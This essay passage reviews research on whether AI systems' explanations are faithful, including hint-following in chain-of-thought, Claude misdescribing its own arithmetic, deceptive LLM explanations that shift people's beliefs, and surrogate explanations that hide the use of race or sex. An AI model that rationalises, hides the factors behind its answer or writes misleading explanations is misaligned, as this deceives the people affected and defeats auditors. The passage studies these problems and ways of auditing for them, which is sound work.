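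In both cases the person reading sees a hint, some reasoning and an answer that agrees with the hint. To make the problem harder, the researchers discarded reasoning that contained the words "hint", "expert" or "metadata". (They did not apply this filter to one kind of hint, which made it look as if the model had already given an answer.)

They trained one set of probes on activations from before the reasoning to distinguish cases in which the model would switch its answer from all other cases, including those in which it would resist the hint. The average AUC was between 0.65 and 0.82, depending on the model and the type of question or hint. That is well above chance, but at 0.65, a probe given one case of each kind would rank them in the wrong order about one time in three.

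They then compared probes with GPT-5-nano, a small language model that read the whole exchange and judged whether the hint had determined the answer. Probes using only activations from before the reasoning did about as well as GPT-5-nano, while those using activations from the end of the reasoning did better, by a wide margin for Qwen and Gemma and a smaller one for Llama.

Mirtaheri and Belkin conclude that internal activity is a more reliable guide than the text, but their comparison gave the probes an advantage. For most types of question, the probes were trained on 3,200 questions, each with a hint towards every option in turn, while GPT-5-nano, which read the text, had only written instructions. A stronger model, or one trained on the same examples, might have found more in the text.

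It is also unclear what the probes detected. Models are presumably more likely to follow a hint when they don't know the answer, so a probe could do fairly well just by detecting uncertainty. The researchers say they still need to find out which features the probes rely on and whether those features cause the behaviour.

The same researchers also trained probes to identify the hinted option from the models' activations. For Qwen on general-knowledge questions with an expert's hint, the probes' accuracy was 99% at the start of the reasoning, fell almost to the 25% expected by chance in the middle, and rose to 95% near the end. They suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer. But for Qwen and Gemma, probes at the end could also identify the hinted option when the model had rejected it, so the information can be present without determining the answer.

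A probe could at best show the bank that the 67-year-old loan applicant's age was likely to affect its model's decision. To train the probe, the bank would first have to run many applications through the model with different ages and record which decisions changed. The applicant couldn't use a probe herself, because she has no access to the model's activations.

### Removing the concepts behind an answer

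Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, tested causes more directly. They asked whether a model relies on the same internal concepts when it answers at once and when it answers after reasoning. To identify the concepts they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into a large number of components, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally each component stands for something recognisable, such as "Chinese place names". The team then removed the concepts that were active in both cases and measured how far the probability of the model's answer fell:

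$$\Delta p = P(\text{answer}) - P(\text{answer after removal})$$

If a model gave its answer a probability of 0.9 and this fell to 0.3 without the shared concepts, $\Delta p$ would be 0.6. The team tested five models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families on four sets of questions. They used only cases where the model gave the same answer with and without reasoning. Removing the shared concepts usually had a large effect, while removing the same number of other concepts, chosen at random, had almost none.

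The overlap between the two sets of concepts was a poor predictor of their effect. Cases with above-median overlap had an above-median effect 54% of the time, where 50% would mean no relationship. An auditor who found that a model's reasoning and its direct answer involved similar concepts would therefore still not know whether those concepts mattered.

The concepts also didn't always appear in the written reasoning. In a question about the decline of Chinese folk art, the shared concepts included cultural heritage, which the reasoning discussed, but also translation from Chinese to English and the formal style of exam questions, which it didn't. Wang and colleagues found that concepts important to an answer sometimes went unmentioned, and that some of what the model wrote matched none of the most active concepts. These findings come from a handful of case studies, so they can't show how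 often such mismatches happen. Leaving out a concept like exam style may be harmless, since few readers would want to know about it.

Wang and colleagues treat a high $\Delta p$ as evidence of faithful reasoning and a value near zero as a possible sign of rationalisation. The claim about high values is harder to accept, because a model that decided at once and then wrote a defence of its answer would probably use the same concepts in deciding and in writing the defence, and so would also score highly. The test shows what the answer depends on inside the model, but not whether the written explanation describes it.

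### Adding 36 and 59

In the examples so far, the model reasoned before it answered, so the reasoning could at least influence the answer. But people often ask a chatbot to explain an answer it has already given. In *Tracing the thoughts*, Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59 and examined how it reached 95. The full study is *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025).

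The model used two routes at once, one to estimate the sum and the other to work out its last digit exactly. Together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in school, in which you add 6 and 9 to get 15 and carry the 1.

The schoolbook method justifies the answer, since anyone who follows it will get 95, but the model didn't use it to do the sum. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from texts that people wrote, but had to develop its own way of doing it. This is close to Nisbett and Wilson's account of how people explain their choices. It also fits the case better than calling the explanation a lie, since nothing suggests that the model could have reported its real method and chose not to.

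Claude's explanations were sometimes accurate. When asked for the square root of 0.64, it wrote that it had used the square root of 64, and the researchers found that step in its activations. When asked for the cosine of a large number, it claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of it. When given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards, choosing intermediate steps that would lead to the hinted answer.

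A model may have done a calculation even if researchers find no trace of it. Anthropic says that its method captures only a fraction of what the model computes, even for short prompts, and may introduce artefacts of its own. People needed several hours to understand the result for a prompt of a few dozen words. Positive findings are more reliable when researchers can alter a step and predict the effect. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model answered "Austin", but it answered "Sacramento" after researchers replaced its internal concept of Texas with that of California.

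### Sarkar's argument

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that texts like the account of carrying the 1 are not explanations. When someone asks a model to explain its answer, the model runs again and predicts another series of words. A true explanation would have to draw on facts about how the model produced the answer, such as the training data or the activations involved. It can't reflect those facts if the model has no access to them when writing it. Asking for the answer and the explanation in one prompt doesn't help, because the explanation is still predicted text.

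Sarkar calls language models' explanations of their own answers "exoplanations", because they come from outside the process they are supposed to describe. He objects even to "rationalisation", because he thinks the word implies that the model examines itself more than it does. He illustrates the harm with New York lawyers who filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. They had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it had answered that they were. He thinks these texts can still help a reader evaluate an answer, and he suggests that chatbots offer arguments for and against their answers with a warning that these aren't explanations.

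His warning against taking such texts at face value is sound, and the addition example supports it. But his argument depends on the condition after "if". Most current language models are transformers, which can produce each new word using internal values computed for earlier words, as well as the words themselves. Some information about how the model reached its answer may therefore be available when it writes the explanation. The same trained network also produces both texts, so a tendency that affects its choices could affect what it writes about them. Researchers have to test whether a model uses any of this.

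Sarkar also draws too sharp a contrast between a model's account of itself and methods such as LIME and SHAP, which he presents as properly grounded in the model's mechanism. LIME relies only on how the output changes when the input changes, and an outsider can judge a model's account of itself against the same kind of evidence.

### Can models report anything about themselves?

Researchers can test for access by adding something to a model's activations that appears nowhere in the text. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments of this kind on Claude Opus 4.1 and other models. The researchers told the model that they might inject a "thought" into its activations, then asked whether it noticed one. In some trials they added the activity associated with a concept, such as text in capital letters. In the others they added nothing, to check whether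 the model would falsely report a thought. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) uses a similar test, in which the model is told that half the trials are controls.

Models sometimes correctly reported that a concept had been injected into their internal activity and identified it. In the best examples, Claude Opus 4.1 did so immediately, before writing anything about the concept, so it could not have detected it by reading its own words. Some other models also did this, but less often. These results show that a model's statements about itself can reflect its internal activity.

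It does so only in an artificial case, and only some of the time. The researchers also warn that part of a correct report may be invented. Claude Opus 4.1 described one injected thought as "overly intense", a detail that may have been an embellishment encouraged by the prompt. A single sentence can contain both a true statement and a made-up detail, and the reader cannot tell which is which.

Noticing a planted concept is also very different from explaining a decision. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can report how much weight they give to different factors, as psychologists have tested people on their choices of homes and schools. They invented 100 characters who each made one kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, chose between flats that differed in five ways, such as size and ceiling height. For each character they drew five random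 weights between −100 and 100, so Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. They then trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 of each character's choices without showing them the weights.

The models learned to choose much as the characters would. The researchers asked the models how heavily they were weighing each factor, in separate conversations where the models couldn't see their earlier choices. The weights they reported correlated with the weights inferred from their choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. For versions without the training on choices, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so the trained models weren't just using common sense about what people like.

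Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. For comparison, Plunkett and colleagues cite 0.80, found by Morris and colleagues, as the highest result in people.

The comparison is less favourable than it looks. Half of the random weights were negative, so a model could score well just by correctly reporting whether each factor counted for or against an option. If the weights were spread evenly between −100 and 100, a report with every direction right but the same size for every factor would have a correlation of about 0.87. Such a report would reach 0.54 with only about 81% of the directions right. The models could clearly report something about their own preferences, but the correlation doesn't establish that they could report how strong each one was.

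Plunkett and colleagues don't claim the models were introspecting. Training on Macbeth's choices might have taught a model to prefer low ceilings and, as a side effect, to say so, without the model consulting anything when asked. They describe earlier work by Felix Binder and colleagues that comes closer to showing that models have special access to themselves. After training, each model in that study predicted its own answers better than other models could. But a model could do this by working out its answer privately and describing the result, without knowing why it chose that answer.

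Someone who has to rely on a model's explanation needs to know how the model comes to report its weights correctly less than whether it will do so in a new case. Plunkett and colleagues also tested their models on 100 characters whose preferences they had not trained, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal. Training in self-report raised the correlations from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. Common sense could explain some of this accuracy, because the models were now using their ordinary assumptions about what such a person would want.

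The researchers hope that training models on reports that can be checked will also make their reports more accurate when nobody can check them. So far they have shown an improvement only for choices between two options that differ in five listed ways. A loan decision can take that form, but nothing encouraged the models in these experiments to hide a preference, and the researchers rewarded them for stating it. A bank's model, by contrast, may have learned from past decisions to count age against applicants and from past letters never to mention it.

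## Why do people trust explanations they cannot check?

Experiments suggest that many people simply believe the explanations they receive. A loan applicant who can't check the bank's letter, for example, may believe it rather than reserve judgement. An early experiment tested whether a reason needs any content to have an effect.

In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) studied 120 people about to use a photocopier at a university in New York. An experimenter asked to go ahead of each person, giving some people no reason, some a real reason ("because I'm in a rush") and others an empty one ("because I have to make copies", which is true of anyone at a photocopier). The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if the experimenter had more.

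For a small favour, 60% of people agreed when given no reason, 93% when given the empty reason and 94% when given the real one. For a large favour, the figures were 24%, 24% and 42%. Langer and colleagues concluded that people often handle small requests by habit. They notice that the other person has given a reason and agree without taking in what it was, but they start to listen when the favour is larger.

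Andrew Gelman (2024) argues in *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* that this study's data are too noisy to support the claim that any reason will do, although writers on persuasion often cite it as proof. Only 15 or 16 people heard each version of the small request, and the 33-percentage-point gap in agreement between no reason and the empty reason had a standard error (roughly, the typical size of a chance difference) of 14 points. When he combined small and large favours, 37.5% of people had agreed without a reason, 50% with the empty reason and 62.5% with the real one.

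Folkes ran similar experiments for *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984) and got different results. People were less willing to give way to someone who didn't want to wait than to someone who felt really sick, so they evidently listened to the reason. Langer's team replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not. Gelman points out that this is a much weaker claim than the popular version.

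A refused loan is serious, so even on Langer's account we would expect the applicant to read her letter carefully. If she believes the letter, it is probably because of its content.

### Empty explanations from software

*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) tested empty explanations on 189 people, few of whom knew much about pensions. Participants chose the age at which imaginary Americans should start claiming their state pension to get the most money over their lifetimes. After each of ten practice cases, everyone saw the best answer. One group saw only the answer, while a second also read an empty explanation, for example that claiming at 70 would bring this person the most benefits in the long run. A third group saw the answer with a useful explanation, for example that this person would live a long time and should therefore claim later to get higher monthly payments.

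Everyone then did ten more cases without help. People who had read useful explanations missed the best age by an average of 2.5 years, compared with 3.1 years for those who had read empty explanations and 2.9 years for those who had read none. People learned nothing from the empty explanations, yet they were as satisfied with the software as those who had read useful ones.

The finding about satisfaction is weaker than it sounds. Two of the three statements that measured it asked whether people had enjoyed the software, and only one mentioned its explanations. People given empty explanations were also no more satisfied with the practice session than people given none, although the researchers had expected them to be. The experiment shows that a satisfaction survey can fail to distinguish a useful explanation from an empty one, but not that an empty explanation makes people more satisfied.

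Other results are mixed. Shymanski and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Malin Eiband and colleagues in which empty explanations raised trust in a food recommendation system as much as real ones did. They also cite Bingjie Liu, who found that empty explanations raised trust only when people thought they came from a human. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), people rated a system higher on a trust questionnaire once it provided explanations, whether as rules, pictures or ordinary language.

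Explanations can also reduce trust. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) found that people trusted a highly accurate classifier less after seeing an explanation. The researchers suggest that people had assumed the classifier reasoned as a human would, and that the explanation disappointed them. A company that wants trust may therefore do better with an explanation its customers expect than with an accurate one.

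### Trusting, following and deciding well

These studies may measure how much people say they trust a system, how often they follow its advice, or how often they make the right decision. An explanation can raise the first two without raising the third.

Suppose a loan officer decides 100 applications with the help of a model that is right about 80 of them. The figures in this table are invented.

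| What she sees | Her stated trust (out of 7) | Times she follows the model | Times she follows it when it is wrong | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 4 | 80 | 10 of 20 | 80 |
| With a persuasive explanation | 6 | 94 | 18 of 20 | 78 |
| With an explanation she can check | 6 | 80 | 4 of 20 | 92 |

The persuasive explanation makes the officer trust the model more and follow it more often, but she makes two more mistakes. With the explanation she can check, she follows the model no more often than she did without an explanation, but she makes better decisions because she follows it in different cases.

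Researchers call it over-reliance when someone follows a system's wrong advice. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, caution that this isn't always a misjudgement. If a system is right 99.999% of the time and a person only 60%, she should follow it when she is unsure, even though it will occasionally be wrong. They would judge her by whether she relied on whichever was more likely to be right, the system or her own judgement.

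People can also overestimate what they have learned from an explanation. John-Mathews (2021), in *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI*, asked 400 adults in France to imagine that a bank's AI system had refused them a loan of €1,500. A quarter received no explanation. The others saw a full points scorecard, a chart of SHAP values, or two counterfactuals, one giving a loan amount the bank would have accepted and the other a loan period. They rated their abilities from 1 to 7 and then answered two test questions on each.

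| Explanation | Felt able to change the application | Test score (out of 2) | Felt able to predict other cases | Test score (out of 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.97 | 0.49 | 3.93 | 0.78 |
| Scorecard | 4.84 | 1.36 | 5.02 | 1.22 |
| SHAP | 4.46 | 0.55 | 4.31 | 0.80 |
| Counterfactuals | 4.86 | 1.05 | 4.36 | 0.56 |

People who saw SHAP values felt more able to change their application and to predict other cases, but they did hardly any better on the tests. People who read counterfactuals felt better at predicting other cases but were worse at it than people with no explanation. John-Mathews suggests that the counterfactuals drew their attention to two features and away from the rest.

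The test was hard partly because applicants had to ask for more money to improve their chances, which few people would guess. People who saw SHAP explanations were the most accurate at saying whether a feature had counted for or against them, the task that suits SHAP best. They scored 1.52 out of 2, compared with 1.06 for people who saw no explanation. Only the scorecard improved scores on all three tests.

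Testing people's understanding may help correct this kind of overconfidence. Shymanski and colleagues describe a study by Michael Chromik and colleagues in which people who had received explanations rated their own understanding lower after trying to answer questions about the system. Loan applicants usually don't get to test their understanding until they apply again.

### What the explanation leaves out

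The loan applicant's letter is more dangerous than an empty explanation because it gives her a specific, respectable reason. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) tested how people respond to an explanation that leaves out the features they would object to.

The researchers first asked 47 law students which information a model should use to decide whether a defendant is too risky to release on bail. The students most often ruled out race and gender, and most wanted the model to consider previous jail time and missed court dates. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender but ignored jail time and missed court dates. Its rules were simple enough to read, so they could show some students the model itself.

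Forty-one of the 47 students took part in the main experiment. Each saw either the model's real rules or one of three surrogates, each of which matched at least 97% of the model's decisions. The researchers asked the students whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

Only 9.1% of those who saw the real rules trusted the model, as did 10% of those who saw a surrogate that included race and gender. When the surrogate left out race and gender, 70% trusted the model, and 88% did when it also included jail time and missed court dates. The researchers had warned everyone that the explanations showed only correlations, not causes.

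Each group had only about ten students, so 9.1% is probably one person. The exact percentages are therefore unreliable, but the gap between about one in ten and almost nine in ten is too large to attribute to chance.

Unlike the people at the photocopier, who agreed out of habit, these students checked the rules for race and gender and rejected the model when they found them. But they wrongly assumed that a feature missing from the explanation was also missing from the model. The loan applicant would make the same mistake if she concluded from the letter that the bank had not considered her age.

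Lakkaraju and Bastani gave the remaining six students a tool for exploring different explanations of the same model, for instance by asking how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted the model. This is encouraging, but the sample was very small, and nobody had set up the tool to mislead them.

A bank could also hide a feature by giving only counterfactuals that don't mention it. A companion study, *Some Critical and Ethical Perspectives on the Empirical Turn of AI Interpretability* (John-Mathews, 2021), divided 800 people among eight versions of the loan refusal. In half of the versions, the model used the applicant's sex, and only those versions listed sex among the inputs. Participants imagined having the details of a real woman from the German Credit data, whom the model had refused but would have accepted if she had been a man. The counterfactuals mentioned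 only the amount and length of the loan.

People who read the counterfactuals criticised the decision no more often when it was sexist than when it wasn't. When the model used sex to decide, 38% of those who read the counterfactuals criticised the decision, compared with 55% of those given no explanation. When the model did not use sex, 39% of those who read the same counterfactuals criticised it.

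John-Mathews compared three kinds of explanation with no explanation on four measures. This drop in criticism was the only clear difference in the twelve comparisons, so it might be a fluke. The scorecard was also a poor test of whether a fuller explanation would expose the sexism. It gave men only two more points than women, and the applicant was nine points short of the threshold, so a careful reader could have concluded that her sex had not decided the case.

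His argument about incentives is convincing even if the size of the effect is uncertain. Suppose a bank tries several kinds of explanation on its customers and keeps the one that draws the fewest complaints. It would probably choose the counterfactuals, which never mention sex. This could have the same result as a pretext, even if the bank only wanted to satisfy its customers.

An explanation may also give people with higher education enough information to object to a decision while doing little for others. Among people with higher education who saw the scorecard or SHAP values, 78% wanted to contest the sexist decision and 47% the other one. Among those without higher education, the figures were 36% and 32%.

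### Too much information

In July 2026, Correll, Havens and Nourani reported in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* that true but irrelevant detail could make a biased model look better. They define "trust junk" as explanatory material that increases trust without helping anyone judge the model. Their model predicted that black men would fail the American bar exam and that everyone else would pass. It was right 93.7% of the time, but predicting that every candidate would pass would have been right 94.8% of the time.

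In the study, 83 people each judged whether eight candidates would pass an exam. One group saw the candidate's profile, the model's prediction and a note on who had built the model. A second group also saw statistics on the model's accuracy. A third group saw all this plus charts comparing the candidate with others and short profiles of three similar candidates. The short profiles gave those three candidates' real exam results, which helped to hide the model's prediction that every black man would fail.

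People who saw the fullest display agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups. Their average trust score was 25.3, compared with 16.8 for those with the least information, and they were more satisfied with the explanation. In the group with the least information, 12 of 28 people raised concerns about race or gender, a larger share than in either of the other groups. No one completely worked out the model's rule.

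The effect on perceived fairness was less consistent. On a seven-point scale, the average rating for racial fairness was 3.9 in the group with the least information and 4.8 in the other two. Ratings of gender bias, overall bias and ethics did not differ significantly between the groups.

The experiment is good evidence about trust and reliance, but it doesn't show whether the extra information led to worse decisions. Participants were right about two-thirds of the time overall, but the paper gives no separate accuracy figure for each group. It does report that 89.3% of the mistakes made with the fullest display came from following the model, compared with 75.3% in the other groups. However, people who follow a model more often have fewer chances to go wrong by overruling it, so this percentage can rise even if the total number of mistakes doesn't.

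### Arguments for the wrong answer

*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), a study led from MIT, measured accuracy more directly. In it, 589 Americans each rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). They then saw an AI system's verdict, which was sometimes wrong, and could change their rating. Half of the design used verdicts alone, and the other half added an explanation from GPT-3, an early language model.

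A false verdict without an explanation raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points. Adding an explanation raised it by another 0.32, so most of the increase came from the verdict alone. False verdicts also made people doubt true headlines, especially when they came with an explanation. The effect of verdicts without explanations fits a finding from earlier research cited in *Right, No Matter Why* (2023) that people often accept an algorithm's recommendation without being told how it works.

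Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. The rating scale may have limited the effect of honest explanations. Someone who rates a true headline at 4 can move up by only one point after an honest explanation, but can move down by three after a deceptive one. The researchers had not planned this comparison. They suggest a different cause, that false explanations may be more novel or emotional.

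People who did well on a test of reflective thinking were no better at resisting the deceptive explanations. Faulty logic made the explanations less persuasive, so readers were paying some attention to the argument. False premises are harder to catch when the conclusion follows from them, because the reader has to know the facts.

The researchers gave GPT-3 a headline and the start of a sentence, such as "This is FALSE because", and GPT-3 completed the sentence. So even its honest explanations justified a verdict that someone else had chosen. The participants could have caught a false explanation by checking the facts in the headline, but this would not have shown them how the verdict was reached.

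### When checking is cheap

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps someone make a decision to the extent that it lets her verify the answer. This is a less pessimistic reading of these results, which could also suggest that explanations mostly mislead people.

In their clearest example, an AI system claims that there is a way through a maze, and the user has to decide whether it's right. Without an explanation, she must trust the system or solve the maze herself. If the system highlights a path, she can quickly check whether it crosses a wall. A faulty path doesn't prove that there is no way through, so she may still have to solve some mazes herself, but she will catch many of the system's mistakes.

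Suppose an explanation always lets her tell when the system is right, and she solves the problem herself whenever it is wrong. If the system is right in a share $a$ of cases and she would be right in a share $h$ of the rest, then

$$\text{combined accuracy} = a + (1-a)h$$

Even a very poor system helps a little if its correct answers are easy to recognise. In Fok and Weld's example, a person who is right 80% of the time and a system that is right only 10% of the time would together be right in $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.8 = 82\%$ of cases.

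Most explanations don't help people check whether an answer is right. Fok and Weld describe a film review that praises the special effects but concludes that the film was terrible. A model classifies the review as positive and highlights the praise. The highlighting may accurately show what influenced the model, but the reader can't tell from it that the answer is wrong. By contrast, someone who asks where Einstein was born can check the answer against a highlighted sentence from a source she trusts.

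Fok and Weld tested their theory against 29 results from earlier studies of people making decisions with AI advice. In the five where they judged that the explanation let people verify the advice, the person and the system together did better than either did alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people who saw just the system's answer and its confidence score also did better than either alone. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the studies themselves when the results were already known, which makes it easier to find a pattern that fits.

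In a maze study, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found less over-reliance when the explanation made checking easy. This suggests that some people who follow bad advice may do so because checking it seems to take more effort than it is worth, rather than because they are gullible.

Suppose a model is wrong in 5% of cases, and each mistake takes an hour to fix. If checking catches every mistake, it saves an average of $0.05 \times 60 = 3$ minutes per case. A sensible person would therefore trust the model blindly if each check took ten minutes, but would have a reason to check if an explanation cut that to one minute.

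Another approach is to make people think before they see the advice. Danry and colleagues describe an experiment on food choices in which limiting access to an AI system's recommendations led people to consider its explanations more carefully and reduced over-reliance, though participants found this more demanding. This approach makes people put effort into checking, whereas the highlighted path reduces the effort needed.

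### Checking the answer or checking the reason

The highlighted path lets the user check that there is a way through the maze, but not how the system found it. The system might have tried every route or copied the solution from a file, and the path would be equally good proof. Fok and Weld accept this, and argue that for a single decision, an unfaithful explanation is good enough if it lets the person verify the answer.

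When Claude explains how it added 36 and 59, it describes the schoolbook method, which shows that the sum is correct but isn't the method the model used. A reader who only wants the sum loses nothing by trusting this explanation, but it misleads a reader who wants to know how the model will handle the next sum.

The people in the maze study had to decide whether to accept a model's recommendation, but in the loan applicant's case the bank has already accepted it. She wants to know why the bank refused her and whether she can challenge the refusal. If the model predicted that she wouldn't repay, even the bank can't easily check that prediction, because she never got the loan.

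Almost all the evidence that easy checking helps comes from tasks in which people check an answer, such as mazes and factual questions. The experiments with biased models are closer to the applicant's problem, because the important question was which features the model had used. People in those experiments could see that an explanation looked reasonable, but they had little or no way to find out what it had left out. The main exceptions are the six law students who could explore the bail model and, unlike the applicant, could ask about race directly.

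Checking the wrong thing might make a false reason more convincing. If the applicant orders her credit report and finds that her history really is short, she may trust the bank's letter more, although the report can't show why the bank refused her.

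## What would make a stated reason checkable, or unnecessary?

The loan applicant's credit report describes her, but she needs evidence about the bank's decision. The bank could provide some by using a model she can read, or by setting its rules in advance and keeping records that others can inspect later. Outsiders could look for evidence through tests and audits, and cryptographers have built proofs that a bank could attach to its letters. Some philosophers think such evidence may be unnecessary, because a decision can deserve trust even when nobody knows what produced it.

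### Models simple enough to read

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that organisations making high-stakes decisions should stop trying to explain black boxes and use readable models instead. Suppose the bank lends to anyone with at least 60 points on a scorecard. The 67-year-old gets 30 points for income, 10 for credit history and 25 for owning her home, and loses 10 for being over 65, which leaves her with 55. She can see that she would have had 65 without the age deduction, or 70 with a long credit history, which is worth 25 points. She can therefore tell from the scorecard, without a separate explanation method, that both factors were real reasons for the refusal.

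Afroogh and colleagues argue that if a surrogate matched a black box completely, including its workings, the system would no longer be a black box, and nobody would need a method to explain it.

Rudin thinks readable models are often as accurate as black boxes when the data consist of meaningful items such as income and age, although the usual objection to them is that they are less accurate. In one of her examples, a few short rules about age, sex and previous offences predict rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts have used. The rules count being a very young man against a defendant. Many people would object to that, and they can do so because the rules are visible. Rudin and Joanna Radin also describe a 2018 competition that asked teams to build a black box from credit data and then explain it. Rudin's team entered a readable model instead, after finding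 that it was about as accurate.

Babic and Cohen also favour readable models but expect them to be somewhat less accurate in certain fields, including parts of medicine. They would rather accept that loss openly than hide it behind a post-hoc explanation. Babic and colleagues add that an equally accurate simple model may not exist, and that developers can struggle to find one even when it does. Developers are more likely to find one when a few quantities can summarise the data, as is more likely with a loan file of 20 entries than with a brain scan.

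In lending, using explainable models may cost little. *Cognitive oracles* (Esposito, Bruschi and Sciuto, 2026) cites a study of credit scoring in which the best black-box models earned 15 to 20 basis points (0.15 to 0.20 percentage points) a year more than their explainable counterparts. On €100 million of loans, the difference would be €150,000 to €200,000 a year. A regulator might consider that a fair price for letters whose reasons people can check, but a bank has little incentive to pay it voluntarily.

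Even with a readable model, the applicant has to take the bank's word that it used this model and that no loan officer overruled it. The scorecard also doesn't show why its designer chose those features. If it deducted points for retirement instead of age, she could see the deduction and challenge it, but she couldn't tell whether the designer had meant retirement as a substitute for age. And a scorecard with 400 entries might be readable to the bank's analysts but not to her.

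### Rules before the decision, records during it

The experiment on hiring a police chief suggests that people discriminate less when they commit to criteria before they see the applicants. A published rule also gives outsiders something to check decisions against. Suppose a bank announces that it refuses anyone with under three years of credit history unless they earn more than €40,000. If a loan officer then lends to someone with two years of history and an income of €30,000, the officer has broken the rule, and showing this doesn't require guessing at her motives.

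A dated rule also shows when an organisation changes its criteria. Babic and colleagues imagine a flu outbreak in which doctors first treat the sickest patients, discover that this favours white patients, and switch to treating the poorest, most of whom are black. The racial mix of patients treated over the whole period may be balanced, and each criterion is defensible. But Babic and colleagues think the doctors should at least disclose the switch and their reason for it, which may itself need defending.

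Rules can't cover everything. A lender who wants to exclude older people can choose criteria that few of them meet, or include a vague one, such as "stable prospects", and apply it as he likes.

A record made during the decision can show whether the lender followed the rule. *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) proposes that organisations create a "decision-evidence packet" for each automated decision. The packet covers the person's data, the model's prediction, the explanation and the version of the policy in force. The explanation includes how the result would have changed if a protected attribute, such as age, had been different. The organisation adds the time and the model's identity, then signs the packet digitally.

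A program computes a short fingerprint of each packet, called a hash, which changes if anyone alters even one character. It combines the hashes in groups of 32 into new hashes, and repeats this until one is left. The organisation signs that last hash and links it to the previous signed hash, so that it can't change an old packet without detection.

With 10,000 packets, this takes three levels of grouping. According to the paper, an auditor needs about three other hashes to check one packet. In an ordinary tree of this kind, she would need the other 31 hashes in the group at each level, up to 93 in all, which is still a tiny download.

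The log shows that nobody has changed a packet, but the packet may have been false from the start. The explanation depends on a diagram of the organisation's beliefs about cause and effect, and the log preserves a fingerprint of that diagram whether or not the diagram is correct. The design also assumes that only approved organisations can write to the log.

A record of a human decision mainly helps against bad memory. If the forgetful loan officer knew on Tuesday that the applicant's age was her reason for refusing the loan, a note made that day could have prevented Friday's mistake. If age influenced her without her noticing, she would have written down credit history as her reason on Tuesday too. A record would not stop a lying officer, who could still write down his pretext.

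Records are more useful when a model makes the decision, because someone else can run the application through the model again without relying on the explanation in the packet.

### Who can collect comparable cases?

In a paired test, an investigator presents two applicants who differ only in the feature she suspects of influencing the decision. In a similar study published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers in Boston and Chicago nearly 5,000 invented résumés with randomly assigned names. Employers responded to 9.65% of those with typically white names and 6.45% of those with typically black names.

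Because the names were assigned at random, the result is strong evidence that they affected employers' decisions. But most résumés were rejected whatever the name, so the study can't show which of the rejected ones would have succeeded under a different name. Similarly, a loan applicant could use such a result to show that a bank tends to discriminate by age, but not that it refused her because of her age.

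One applicant can't easily run such a test herself. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025) object in *ExpProof* that checking explanations for consistency puts the whole burden of proof on the customer. Inventing applications would also be risky, because it is a federal crime in the US to knowingly make a false statement to an insured bank to influence a loan. Investigators who test lenders therefore tend to send people to ask about loans without formally applying, which shows how staff treat enquiries but not how the bank scores applications.

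The bank already has the files and can lawfully compare them, and a regulator can demand them. US credit law keeps the results of some voluntary self-tests confidential if the lender corrects the problems it finds. This encourages banks to look for discrimination, but it can also keep the evidence from the people they refused.

Applicants can also pool their information. In the EU, people have a right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, and they can pass it on to a consumer group or researcher. Volunteers may not be typical, but this matters little if the researcher only needs two matching applicants who got different results.

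Some of the pooling has already happened for US mortgages, but not for ordinary personal loans. The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act requires lenders to report their decisions, and the public data include applicants' age groups and the stated reasons for refusals. The data leave out credit scores, so a lender accused of favouring younger applicants can reply that those applicants had better scores.

### Letting an auditor run the model

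An auditor with access to the bank's model can rerun the application with a different age, a different credit history, or both. She doesn't need to understand how the model works internally, and each run may take less than a second.

She does need to know she has the right model. Yadav and colleagues point out that a company could use one model for decisions and another for explanations, substitute a different model for particular customers, or change the model after the audit. Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars, whose software reduced emissions when it detected an official test.

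To detect a substitution, the auditor can pick past decisions at random and run them again. If the model she received gives a different result from the recorded one in a share $s$ of all cases, the chance that a sample of $n$ cases includes at least one such difference is

$$1-(1-s)^n$$

If 5% of the decisions differ, checking 59 cases gives her a 95% chance of finding at least one that does. If only 1% differ, she needs 299 for the same chance. But she has to pick the cases from a complete list of decisions, with the data the bank really used, which is a good reason to keep a log the bank can't rewrite.

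An auditor with access to the model still has to decide what to test. If she changes only applicants' ages, she will miss a model that uses retirement as a stand-in for age. And if a loan officer looked at the model's score and then made up his own mind, she can't rerun his decision with different inputs.

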